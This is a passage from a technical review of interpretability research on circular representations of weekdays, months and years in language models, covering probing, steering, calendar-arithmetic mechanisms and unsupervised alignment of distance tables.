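In layer 7 of GPT-2, Engels and colleagues found one cluster with the days of the week in a circle, one with the months and one with the years of the twentieth century. All three were in calendar order. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, they found circles of days and months, but not of years. (They also intervened on the weekday and month circles to test whether the models calculate with them.)

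The circle was usually clearest in the second and third principal components. The first component measured how strongly the cluster was active as a whole, and stronger activations lay further from the centre of the circle, so the complete shape is more like a cone. A plot of only the first two components would have shown the cone from the side and could easily have hidden the circle.

Mistral's clusters also contained words other than the names of days and months. The points for "weekend" were between those for Saturday and Sunday, and the seasons were among the months, with "winter" between December and January. This is an advantage of searching without labels, because a researcher who had collected activations for only the seven day names would not have seen where "weekend" fell.

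The order is also good evidence, because neither the clustering nor PCA used the calendar. If twelve months were arranged at random around a circle, the chance of finding them in calendar order, in either direction, would be about 1 in 20 million. For seven days it is 1 in 360, which rises to about 1 in 60 if someone checks all six planes formed by four components. A weekday circle in one model would not be conclusive on its own, but it appeared in both models, alongside a circle of months.

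### How much of this was discovery?

People did much of the searching. Engels and colleagues looked at plots of roughly 500 of GPT-2's 1,000 clusters and 2,000 of Mistral's 2,700. They picked out the three GPT-2 circles by eye, then checked whether the indices would also have singled them out.

Engels and colleagues averaged each index over up to four planes per cluster, then ranked all 1,000 clusters by the separability index multiplied by one minus the mixture index. Days came 9th, years 15th and months 28th, so inspecting the top 28 clusters would have been enough to see all three circles. However, the result depends on how the indices are combined. When they instead ranked the clusters on each index separately and scored each cluster by the better of its two positions, days came 8th and years 12th, but months fell to 105th.

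Neither index tests specifically for a circle. If seven tight clusters of points are scattered irregularly, so that no two of the lines joining them are parallel or perpendicular, their exact positions give a separability index of 2.52 bits, which is higher than for an even circle. A group of unrelated words could therefore score well just because each word forms its own cluster. This may partly explain why several clusters with no obvious meaning ranked above the weekdays.

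Engels and colleagues could not explain why they found so few interpretable structures. Perhaps they failed to understand some of the high-scoring clusters, most structures need more than two dimensions, the clustering was too weak, or models contain few such structures. So the search shows that a calendar circle can be found without anyone specifying it, but it gives little evidence of how many other concepts have a similar geometry.

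Neuroscientists have found a circle in brain activity while relying less on visual inspection. Some neurons in a mouse's brain fire most when its head points in a particular direction. In 2019, Rishidev Chaudhuri and co-workers, and separately Erik Rybakken, Nils Baas and Benjamin Dunn, recovered the circle of head directions from recordings of many such neurons without using measurements of the head. They treated the activity of all the neurons at one moment as a point, then looked for a loop among the points with persistent homology. This method from topology connects points within a certain distance of each other and gradually increases that distance. A hole that stays open over a wide range of distances indicates a loop. The researchers assigned each moment an angle around the loop and used the measured head direction only to check the result.

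The same test could be applied to weekdays. For seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, the hole would appear at a distance of 0.87, when neighbouring days connect, and close at 1.95, when every pair of days connects. But a mouse turning its head fills in the whole ring, while weekday names give only seven clusters, and researchers disagree about how far a model fills the gaps between them.

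### Do sparse autoencoders keep a circle in one piece?

The clustering step assumes that an SAE's directions for a circle can be reassembled. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, tested this assumption directly. They distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold:

- **Capture.** A small, fixed set of directions reconstructs every point. The set is no larger than the number of dimensions that the manifold occupies, which is two for a flat circle.
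- **Shattering.** Each direction covers its own stretch of the manifold, and directions for different stretches are rarely active together.
- **Dilution.** Many redundant directions cover overlapping stretches, and no small set of them is sufficient.

In symbols, a set *S* of directions captures the manifold *M* if the reconstruction error stays below a chosen limit *ε* everywhere on it:

$$\Big\lVert x-\sum_{i\in S} z_i(x)\,D_i\Big\rVert\le\varepsilon \quad\text{for every } x\in M$$

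Here *zᵢ*(*x*) is the amount of direction *Dᵢ* that the SAE uses. Bhalla and colleagues first trained SAEs on artificial activations, each a sum of points from a few of 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices. The SAEs captured the shapes best when they could use about four directions at a time. They shattered the shapes when they could use fewer directions and diluted them when they could use more.

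They then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. For each of several manifolds, they added directions one by one, each time choosing the one that explained the most remaining variation. The reconstructions kept improving well after there were more directions than dimensions in the manifold, which is a sign of dilution. Individual directions responded to particular weekdays. On the timeline, some responded to a decade, and others responded to the last digit of the year and so became active once every ten years.

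A person who looked at one direction at a time would therefore see a detector for Tuesdays, or for years that end in the same digit, and could easily miss the week or the timeline it is part of. Two SAEs trained on the same activations often learn different dictionaries, partly because there are many equally good ways to divide a circle into pieces.

To find out which pieces belong together, Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on the manifolds for days, colours and temperature. They used labels to choose the three most important directions for each manifold, then checked whether each measure would group those three together. Cosine similarity, the measure that Engels and colleagues had used, failed. One of the two measures that worked best was the probability that one direction is active when another is. The other came from the Ising model, which physicists developed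 for magnets:

$$p(s)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}\,s_i s_j+\sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

Each *sᵢ* is 1 if direction *i* is active and −1 if it isn't. The term *hᵢ* accounts for how often the direction is active in general, so that a direction that is nearly always active doesn't appear related to everything else. The coupling *Jᵢⱼ* measures the remaining connection between directions *i* and *j*. It is positive if they tend to be active together and negative if they exclude each other, as detectors for Tuesday and Friday would. A strong coupling of either sign suggests that the two directions belong to the same manifold.

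This comparison gives a good reason to consider which directions are active together as well as where they point. Engels and colleagues had already suggested combining the two. But the comparison involved only nine directions, so it doesn't refute the earlier search. Three directions spread evenly around a circle have cosine similarities of −0.5 with one another, so cosine similarity wouldn't group them directly, but a larger set might still form the chain of neighbours that the clustering needs.

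Bhalla and colleagues grouped an SAE's directions by their Ising couplings and recovered known manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias. They also found one they had not known about, which encodes how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is. As with the weekdays, a person had to recognise what it represented. Bhalla and colleagues consider grouping directions after training a workaround, because the SAE's loss doesn't reward it for keeping a manifold together.

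### Fitting a curve without choosing its shape

With labels, a researcher can look for a manifold without an SAE. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, gives a method for cases where the values of a concept are known but its shape is not. It assumes that an activation is a sum of two parts:

$$x=\phi(z)+\eta(\xi)$$

The first part depends only on the concept's value *z*, such as a release date, and traces out the manifold. The second depends on everything else about the input. An ordinary probe tries to predict *z* itself from *x*. Modell's probe also searches for the function of *z* that a linear formula can predict best:

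$$\min_{f,\,w,\,b}\;\sum_i\big(f(z_i)-w^{\top}x_i-b\big)^2+\lambda_w\lVert w\rVert^2+\lambda_f\!\int f''(z)^2\,dz$$

The last term penalises functions that bend sharply. A further condition fixes the average of *f* at 0 and its variance at 1, because otherwise a constant function would give a perfect score. The probe then looks for the next-best function that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Finally, it regresses the activations on each function *fₖ* to find the direction *uₖ* that encodes it. The estimated manifold is

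$$\hat\phi(z)=u_1f_1(z)+\dots+u_df_d(z)$$

For an evenly spaced circle, the first two functions should be a sine and a cosine, and the researcher doesn't have to propose them. The method therefore requires less advance knowledge of the shape than SMDS, which needs a table of distances. It still needs a label for every activation, and the researcher must decide which values are neighbours. To find a closed loop, for example, the researcher must allow the last value to connect to the first.

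Modell applied the probe to layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, using Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets of songs, films and books and of places in the United States. Some of the functions it found were easier to predict from new activations than the date or the coordinates. Modell then rotated the functions, which made them easier to interpret. The rotated functions for time roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, and many of those for space picked out individual states.

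This doesn't show whether the model stores a map or a list of regions. Separate directions for each state would produce such functions, but so would a smooth map that bends through enough dimensions. Steering activations along the time manifold influenced the release years the model gave for famous works, so the manifold is more than a by-product of the fit.

The method also assumes that a concept's value is independent of everything else in the activation. This is doubtful for release dates, because musical styles and film genres change over the decades. If the model represents an artist's genre, some of that information could end up in the estimated manifold for time.

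### Comparing methods by what they make a model write

The methods' fits are hard to compare because each method assumes a different shape. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the methods by their effect on a model's output. It tests ten methods on four models, using animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years, plus a control set of unrelated words such as "rain" and "chair".

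Each method first finds a region of activation space for a concept. The researchers then draw a random point *s* from that region and move the model's activation *h* towards it while the model responds to an unrelated prompt:

$$h'=(1-\alpha)\,h+\alpha s$$

If the region really represents weekdays, the response should mention a day, and different points should produce different days. Another language model scores the responses from 0 to 2 for whether they express the concept, read fluently and follow the original instruction. A fourth score measures how evenly they cover the concept's values. The overall result is the harmonic mean of the four, which is low if any one of them is low. These are the results for days:

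| Method | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.87 | **1.86** | **1.80** |
| One direction (difference in means) | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.55 |
| Selected SAE directions | 1.31 | 1.40 | 0.54 |
| Flat subspace, best of five methods | 1.84 | 1.81 | 1.72 |
| Closed curve through all seven days | **1.93** | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Closed curve fitted with some days withheld | 1.84 | 1.69 | 1.64 |

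A single direction did poorly, which supports the original argument against representing every concept with just one direction. The curve did clearly better than the flat subspaces only in Gemma, and it did worse in Llama. Appapogu and colleagues tested the curve only on days, although years also have an order.

The SAE directions may have scored low because the subspace they spanned passed through zero, whereas the flat subspaces were centred on the concept's average activation. When Appapogu and colleagues centred the flat subspaces on zero instead, those subspaces scored lower too. In most models, however, the right centre was not enough for a high score. Sampling in every direction around the average activation gave a mean score across all concepts of 1.39 in the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, but only 0.31 to 0.63 in the other three.

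The curve's high score in Gemma is also weak evidence for a circle. Withholding days lowered the scores only slightly, but six equally common days already achieve 92% of the maximum diversity, so the small drop doesn't show that the curve passed through the missing days. The score depends on which days a model mentions, not on their order along the curve, so a curve that visited the same seven points in alphabetical order might score just as well.

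## Does the model calculate with the circle?

A model can arrange the weekdays in a circle and still do calendar arithmetic another way. Interventions show that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B can use the circle to identify the day or month named in a question. But researchers have since traced the calculation itself in Llama 3.1 8B, and found that the model adds using ordinary numbers and only then converts the sum back to a day or month.

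### Replacing one day with another

Engels and colleagues gave the models prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is" and "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". Combining the seven days with durations of one to seven days gives 49 questions, and the months give 144. They counted an answer as correct if the right day or month scored highest among the possible answers.

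| Model | Weekdays, correct out of 49 | Months, correct out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Random guessing would get about 7 weekday questions and 12 month questions right. GPT-2 did no better, so having circles of days and months is not enough to do the arithmetic. Llama and Mistral failed at the same kind of problem in plain numbers, such as 5 + 3 modulo 7.

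To test whether Llama and Mistral use their circles, Engels and colleagues recorded the activation *x* at the day's token in every prompt. They kept its first five principal components, *Wx*, and fitted a circular probe *P*, which places each day at its position on a circle of radius 1:

$$P=\arg\min_{P'}\sum_j\big\lVert P'Wx_j-\mathrm{circle}(\alpha_j)\big\rVert^2,\qquad \mathrm{circle}(\alpha)=\Big(\cos\tfrac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\Big)$$

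Here *αⱼ* is the number of the day in prompt *j*. For months, 12 replaces 7. Using only five components limits which circles the probe can fit. The limit is much tighter for months than for days, because twelve averages can differ in eleven independent directions and seven averages in only six.

They then replaced the activation with a new one for a different day, *α*′:

$$x^{*}=\bar{x}+W^{\top}P^{+}\big(\mathrm{circle}(\alpha')-PW\bar{x}\big)$$

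The vector *x̄* is the average activation over all the prompts, and *P*⁺ (the pseudoinverse of *P*) turns a point on the plane back into five components. (Engels and colleagues write *x̄* for *PWx̄*, which must be shorthand, because the subtracted vector needs two components.) The new activation is average except for its place on the circle, and none of it is copied from a run with the new day. If the prompt is "Two days from Monday is" and the researcher moves the activation to Thursday's place, a model that reads the day from the circle should answer "Saturday".

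In the early layers of both models, this replacement changed the answers almost as much as patching in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. It usually worked better than patching only the five principal components, but the comparison was not quite equal, because the five-component patch left the rest of the activation unchanged, and that could still encode the original day. The effect faded at around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token of the prompt.

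The plane from the sparse autoencoder search worked too. Engels and colleagues measured success by subtracting the raw score of the new answer from that of the original, so a negative number means the new answer scored higher. At layer 8 of Mistral, the average was −2.58 with a probe fitted to the prompts and −2.01 with one confined to the autoencoder's plane. When they used the same probes at layer 6 without refitting them, the fitted probe stopped working (0.029), but the one confined to the autoencoder's plane still gave −2.32. The circle Mistral forms in ordinary text is therefore largely the one it uses in calendar questions.

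A further experiment moved Mistral's layer-5 activation to points all over the plane, from the centre of the circle out to twice its radius. The model's top answer depended on the angle, as expected if the angle encodes the day.

Earlier noise experiments with SMDS showed only that a model needs some of the information in a subspace. These replacements go further by showing that a place on the circle is enough to determine which day the later layers use. They don't show how those layers calculate the answer. A model might rotate Monday's point by two sevenths of a turn to reach Wednesday, or it might look up a number for Monday, add two and look up the name for the result. Moving Monday to Thursday's place would change the answer to "Saturday" in either case.

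### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found something close to the second possibility in Llama 3.1 8B. When asked which month is six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then turns 14 into February.

They located the calculation with distributed alignment search, a method that looks for a subspace with a particular causal role. Take the prompts "two months after April" and "six months after October". Suppose that a few directions in the activation at the last token hold the starting month. Copying only those directions from the second prompt into the first should make the model answer as if the question were "two months after October", which is December. The search tries this copy on thousands of pairs of prompts. Each time, it adjusts the directions to make the predicted answer more likely, while the model itself stays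 fixed. If *h* is the activation of the prompt that receives the copy, *h*′ is that of the other prompt and the columns of *R* are the directions, the new activation is

$$h^{*}=h+RR^{\top}(h'-h)$$

This method needs a hypothesis about what the model computes, and it can only test the variables in that hypothesis. Feucht and colleagues ran it separately for months, weekdays, hours on a 24-hour clock and ordinary sums. They looked for the starting item, the number to add and the answer, using 3,584 pairs for training and 512 others for testing. Below is the share of test pairs for which the model gave the predicted answer, in layer 18 at the last token. Each layer first moves information between tokens and then passes each token's activation through a block of neurons. The search looked for the two inputs just before the neurons and for the answer just after them:

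| Task | Starting item | Number to add | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Ordinary sums | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

Immediately after the neurons of layer 18, the figure for the starting month dropped by about 80 percentage points. These neurons therefore combine the two inputs into a result, and they do so in the same place for all four tasks.

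The best evidence that the result is a number comes from patching between tasks. Feucht and colleagues joined the answer subspaces for months and for sums, then copied the part of the activation in this joined subspace from "What month is six months after August?" into a prompt of the form "*a* + *b* =". The model then tended to output 14. Across all such pairs, it gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and it never output a month. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the extra 100 appears because calendar questions never need a hundreds digit, so the model leaves it unspecified.

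Sums of 3 and 15 both lead to March, but they consistently produced different numbers when patched into an addition prompt. If the model had rotated around a circle of twelve months, both sums would have ended at the same point and could not have produced different numbers. Even when the model got the month wrong, as for "twenty months after October", patching revealed the correct sum in 63% of cases, so the model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the result.

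Patching also worked in the other direction. When Feucht and colleagues copied the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". For months, such patches were about as accurate as the model is without intervention, and for all three calendar and clock tasks they succeeded at least 40% of the time. The researchers had trained the subspaces for each task separately, so the search had not optimised for this transfer.

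They then looked for the neurons that write the result, selecting those in layer 18 whose output direction lay largely within the answer subspace. This test selected 28 neurons for ordinary sums, about 0.2% of the layer. It also selected 16 for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, all but one of which were among the 28. Switching off the 28 cut accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the layer's remaining neurons cut it to 86%.

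The neurons fall into groups that respond with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, like the Fourier features that other researchers found for numbers. Rotation around a calendar would require periods of 7, 12 and 24. Two of the neurons track whether the sum is odd or even. Without those two, the model shifted probability from the correct answer to the answers next to it, which have the wrong parity.

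Feucht and colleagues also fitted directions for these periods on ordinary sums alone and used them to steer the answers to calendar questions. On average the answers moved to the intended month, day or hour. But the researchers had to enlarge the circles tenfold, and the steering largely failed on some prompts, such as "three months after January". Fourier features in layer 18 are therefore part of the mechanism that determines the answer, but probably not all of it.

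### Signs that the circle does not do the adding

A model that calculated by rotating around the circle would be as accurate on "four months after November" as on "four months after January", because no month comes first on a circle. Llama 3.1 8B answered every question correctly when the month's number and the duration added up to 12 or less. Its accuracy was 68% for sums that required going past December once, and 31% for larger ones. This drop is weak evidence against rotation by itself, because large sums also tend to involve large durations, which may be harder for other reasons. But it fits well with the patching results, since the model often had the right sum for questions it answered wrongly.

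Feucht and colleagues also repeated the circular probe of Engels and colleagues. At the token for the starting month or day, they found the circle in many successive layers. At the last token, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although the answer already affected the output from layer 18. If the neurons in layer 18 had rotated a point around a circle, the result should have been a point on the answer's circle. But the probe searched only the first five principal components, so it would have missed a circle in smaller ones.

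The results for weekdays are less consistent than those for months. When Feucht and colleagues patched weekday questions into sums, the outputs were consistently four higher than numbering Monday as 1 would predict, as if Monday were 5. Steering worked best with Saturday numbered as 0. People don't agree on which day starts the week, so the model may not have learned a single numbering from their text. Feucht and colleagues call this part of their account messy. They are confident that the model uses the addition neurons for weekdays, but they do not claim to know how it numbers the days.

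### How the two results fit together

Engels and colleagues changed the representation of "August" in early layers, while Feucht and colleagues studied the last token in layer 18, after the model had copied the month to that token. Their findings are compatible if the circle encodes which month the question names and a separate mechanism adds.

Haim and McNamee (2026) independently support this division in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*. They used the same calendar prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. To turn January into February, they added the difference between the two months' average activations, then measured how far the model's preference moved towards the new answer. Changing the starting month or the number of months had most of its effect in roughly the first two thirds of the layers. Changing the last token's activations,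 using averages over prompts with the same answer, had most of its effect in the last third. The switch was sharp and also appeared for weekdays and clock times. Their method moves activations between averages without assuming any shape, so the results support the order of the stages but not the role of the circle.

The model must still convert August into the number 8. In the experiment by Engels and colleagues, the altered activation differed from the average only in its position on the circle, and the models still tended towards the right answer. If Llama 3 8B adds in the same way as Llama 3.1 8B, its later layers must derive the month's number from that position. This requires a nonlinear step, such as neurons that each respond to particular months. The numbers 2 and 12 occupy the same point on a circle of period 10, but February and December are 60 degrees apart on the circle of the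 year, and a linear map that sends both months to the same point flattens the whole circle onto a line.

Nobody has yet explained how the model turns 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues left this step for later work. The circle of answers appears during it, so the calendar's geometry may still play a part there. They also studied only one model, Llama, and only forward steps. Mistral might add differently, and so might Llama when counting backward, for example to find the month four months before July.

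### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

Researchers also disagree about whether the circle is continuous. A model could calculate by rotation even if the arcs between the days meant nothing, because moving by whole days requires only seven points. Continuity matters because researchers often draw a smooth curve through a few average activations and interpret movement along it as gradual change in the concept. If the model has only seven separate states, the curve between them is only a product of the researchers' fit.

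Engels and colleagues tested whether anything lies between the clusters of days by running Mistral on phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and plotting the activations for the day in layer 30. If the circle represented time continuously, the early phrase should lie on the Sunday side of Monday and the late phrase on the Tuesday side. The plot showed this pattern for each day, and "morning" and "evening" gave similar results. Engels and colleagues concluded that Mistral can map intermediate times to their expected places.

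### Smooth steering near the output

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about days of the week, months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages. They recorded activations in layer 28 of 32 and averaged them over all questions with the same answer. They drew a smooth curve through the averages, closing it into a loop for days and months.

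They drew a second curve through the model's average outputs. An output here is a list *p* of probabilities, one for each possible day and one for everything else. The distance between two such lists is

$$d_H(p,q)=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,\big\lVert\sqrt{p}-\sqrt{q}\big\rVert$$

The distance between two lists of probabilities is 0 if they are identical and 1 if each gives all its probability to a different day. The weekday outputs also formed a loop, because the model gives most of its remaining probability to the days next to the right answer. When the answer is Friday, for example, Thursday and Saturday get the next-highest probabilities.

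To steer from an activation *h*₀ to another activation *h*₁, the researchers compared two paths. As *t* goes from 0 to 1, one path is a straight line and the other follows the curve *s*, on which the two activations have positions *u*₀ and *u*₁:

$$\pi_{\text{line}}(t)=(1-t)h_0+t\,h_1,\qquad \pi_{\text{curve}}(t)=s\big((1-t)u_0+t\,u_1\big)$$

On the curve, probability passed smoothly from each day to the next. On the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours. To measure how unusual the outputs became, Wurgaft and colleagues calculated how far they strayed from the curve of natural outputs, added up over the whole path:

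| | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with output distances, along the curve | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Correlation with output distances, straight line | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Departure from natural outputs, along the curve | 0.34 | 0.36 | 2.42 | 5.21 |
| Departure from natural outputs, straight line | 0.93 | 1.09 | 6.95 | 13.49 |

They also worked backwards, searching for activations that would produce a given path along the curve of outputs. For weekdays, those activations followed the original curve better than a straight line did (*R*² of 0.77 against 0.42).

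This is good evidence that the curve is a better guide for steering than a straight line, but weaker evidence about what lies between the days. Part of the orderly result is built in, since a curve drawn through the averages in calendar order has to pass Wednesday and Thursday on its way from Tuesday to Friday. A continuous circle would have given smooth transitions between neighbouring days, but seven separate states could have done so too, because layer 28 is so close to the output that a gradual change in the activation turns fairly directly into a gradual change in the scores for each day. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they controlled outputs directly and not the intermediate quantities from which a model computes them.

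### Seven spokes

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, drew the same kind of curve but steered much earlier. They used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They changed the activation of "Monday" in layer 2 and observed the effects at the full stop, in layer 28 and in the output. If *a* is the original activation, *σ*(*u*) the point at position *u* on the ring and *c* the average for the day in the sentence, the new activation is

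$$x=a+\sigma(u)-c$$

If the model used a continuous circle, equal steps around it should change the output by roughly equal amounts. Instead, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. When Gupta and colleagues steered in layer 28, the output changed smoothly, as Wurgaft and colleagues had found.

The difference between the layers also appeared on the arithmetic questions of Wurgaft and colleagues, so it was not due to the new sentences. Steering at the weekday's token in layer 2 again produced steps, and steering at the last token in layer 28 again produced a smooth change. Steering worked in earlier layers at the weekday's token than at the last token. At the weekday's token, it gave the intended answer about 70% of the time up to layer 14 and never by layer 22. At the last token, it never worked before layer 18 and succeeded 83% of the time by layer 31. This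 agrees with the order of stages Haim and McNamee found.

To measure sensitivity directly, Gupta and colleagues calculated how much a tiny change to the activation in layer 2 alters the activation in layer 28. They did this on a grid covering the ring, its interior and the area just outside it. Sensitivity had seven low points, one at each day, and these extended outwards like the spokes of a wheel. Earlier work had found that small changes to naturally occurring activations tend to have little effect, so they interpret the spokes as the places where the model's real activations lie. This table gives the sensitivity between the days divided by the sensitivity at the days:

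| Direction of the small change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random direction unrelated to the ring | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

If the ring were uniform, all these ratios would be close to 1. In Llama and Mistral, the contrast is strong along the ring and modest in other directions. GPT-2 XL shows almost no contrast except along the ring.

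The steps might come from the output vocabulary, which has seven names for days and none for the points between them. To test this, Gupta and colleagues chose sentences after which a weekday was unlikely to be the next word (2% in total, compared with 74% for the arithmetic questions). They also removed all weekday names from the output before calculating the change. The pattern became weaker, but its seven peaks remained.

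Even so, steps in the response don't prove that the model lacks intermediate values. It could represent time continuously in layer 2 and later round it to the nearest day. Ruling this out requires looking for inputs that put activations between the days.

### Clock times on the ring

Clock times are the obvious candidates for the points between days on the ring. Gupta and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on sentences of the form "It was [time] on [day]", with 22 different hours. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the ring were a continuous week with noon at each day's average, midnight would lie halfway to the next day, or 22 to 30 degrees away. The largest shift they measured was 6.30 degrees. Early hours moved activations towards the previous day and late hours towards the next, as Engels and colleagues had reported for Mistral, but phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy",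 produced shifts of similar size.

Llama does represent the time of day, but almost entirely outside the plane of the weekday ring. The activations varied most along a direction that changed with the time of day, and this direction was at 88 degrees to the plane.

The small shifts within the plane could still affect the model's output, so the researchers tested them with sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", which the model completes with an hour. They moved the activation of "Wednesday" up to halfway towards Thursday or Tuesday. On a continuous ring, this should have pushed the predicted hour towards midnight. The prediction changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about one minute.

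Two controls make this result more convincing. A random change of the same size also had almost no effect (less than 0.03 hours). A change of the same size along the difference between late and early times, with the part along the ring removed, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on its sign. So the intervention was large enough to change the predicted hour and the prompts were sensitive enough to show it, but the direction along the ring had no influence on the time. This is the clearest evidence against reading the ring as continuous time, at least in Llama. Gupta and colleagues did not repeat the clock experiments on Mistral, the model in which Engels and colleagues had seen the shifts.

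### Uncertain days and ordinary text

Points between the days might instead encode uncertainty, which would fit the smooth mixtures of neighbouring days in the model outputs reported by Wurgaft and colleagues. Gupta and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", varying how strongly the wording favoured one day. As the uncertainty grew, activations moved inwards but stayed close to one of the two days' spokes. For days two apart, the average distance from the centre fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, while the angle to the nearest spoke barely changed. If the arcs encoded uncertainty, the activations should have moved around the ring from one day towards the other.

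This test is less decisive than the one with clock times. Tuesday lies halfway along the arc from Monday to Wednesday, so even a model with a continuous ring would have no reason to use that point to represent uncertainty between Monday and Wednesday. A pair of neighbouring days is the best test, but their spokes were too close together for the clusters to separate cleanly.

Finally, they looked for in-between activations in ordinary web text. They collected nearly 50,000 excerpts that end in the name of a day and used a third of them to find the plane of the ring. In the rest, the typical spread of activations for the same day was 0.65 of the ring's radius, not much less than the distance between neighbouring days (0.90), so the ring at first appears to be filled in.

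To find out what caused the scatter, the researchers ran each excerpt seven times, once with each day as its last word, and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each. This removes any shift that affects all the days equally, but not a rotation, because rotating a ring about its centre leaves the average unchanged. If the context had moved days along the ring, the scatter would have remained. Instead, it shrank to 0.23 and the activations formed seven separate clusters, so the preceding text moves the whole ring and mostly leaves the days in their places on it.

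Gupta and colleagues accept that the days are arranged in a circle and question only the meaning of the spaces between them. They acknowledge that nobody fully understands why some regions of activation space are less sensitive than others, which weakens the inference from low sensitivity to separate states. A different curve through the same seven averages might also have given a different result between those averages. Weekdays are an unusually favourable case for finding separate states, since the concept has only seven values. A concept that varies continuously, such as colour, would be a harder test of their view, which they leave to future work.

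## Can items be matched when nobody says which is which?

A researcher can match the items of two systems using only the distances between items within each system, if those distances are irregular enough to tell the items apart. This is harder than RSA, which uses labels to line up the rows of its two distance tables. In unsupervised alignment, the rows of one table are in an unknown order, and the researcher looks for the order that makes the two tables match. This has worked for colours, images and sentences. If the days of the week form a perfectly regular cycle, however, the method can recover the cycle but can't identify which day is Tuesday.

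### Matching two tables of distances

Gromov–Wasserstein alignment treats the task as a minimisation problem. Kawakita and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{GWD}=\min_{\Gamma}\sum_{i,j,k,l}\big(D_{ij}-D'_{kl}\big)^2\,\Gamma_{ik}\,\Gamma_{jl}$$

Here *Dᵢⱼ* is the distance between items *i* and *j* in the first system, such as two cities on a map, and *D*′*ₖₗ* is the distance between items *k* and *l* in the second, such as two unnamed activations. Each entry Γ*ᵢₖ* in the table Γ is the weight with which item *i* is matched to item *k*, and the method may split an item among several partners. The product Γ*ᵢₖ*Γ*ⱼₗ* is zero unless *i* is matched to *k* and *j* to *l*, so the sum only compares the distance between two items with the distance between their matches.

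For example, take London, Paris and Madrid. Kilometres and activation distances have different units, so divide each table by its largest entry. The map then gives roughly 0.3 for London–Paris, 0.8 for Paris–Madrid and 1.0 for London–Madrid. Suppose three unnamed activations have distances of 1.0 for A–B, 0.7 for A–C and 0.4 for B–C. There are six one-to-one matchings. If each match has a weight of 1, the sums are:

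| London | Paris | Madrid | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | C | A | **0.04** |
| C | B | A | 0.28 |
| A | C | B | 0.64 |
| C | A | B | 1.12 |
| A | B | C | 1.48 |
| B | A | C | 1.72 |

In the first row, London–Paris (0.3) is paired with B–C (0.4), Paris–Madrid (0.8) with C–A (0.7), and London–Madrid with B–A (both 1.0). The squared differences are 0.01, 0.01 and 0, which add up to 0.02. The total is 0.04 because the formula counts every pair in both directions. The distances therefore match B to London, although nobody labelled the activations. If the three activations had been equally far apart, all six totals would have been the same.

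### Why a search can stop too early

Three items can be matched with three others in six ways, but twelve can be matched with twelve in 479 million ways, and 93 with 93 in about 10¹⁴⁴. No known method finds the best matching efficiently in every large case, because whether London should be matched with a particular item depends on how all the other cities are matched. Practical methods start from a guess and improve it until no small change helps. They can stop at a local optimum, a matching that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

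A method that swaps two matches at a time, and only when the swap reduces the error, can stop with every item matched wrongly, even on a short timeline. Suppose the items are the years 1900, 1910, 1920 and 1935, and the activations reproduce their spacing exactly. The correct matching then has no error. Matching the timeline backwards gets every year wrong, but the error is small because gaps of 10, 10 and 15 years resemble gaps of 15, 10 and 10. Swapping any two of these backwards matches makes the error at least four times as large, so the method would stop there.

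Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, matched ten classes of images, such as cats and aeroplanes, with texts about the same classes. A standard Gromov–Wasserstein solver never found the best matching and got 33.5% of the classes right on average. Another local solver got 38.0% right. Two slower, more exhaustive solvers found the best matching every time, and it was entirely correct, so the distances were enough to identify the classes in this case.

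Kawakita and colleagues reduce the risk by running the search 500 times from random starting points. They also add a term that smooths Γ and vary its strength between runs. They keep the solution with the lowest GWD, which they can identify without labels. This does not guarantee that they have found the best solution.

### What symmetry hides

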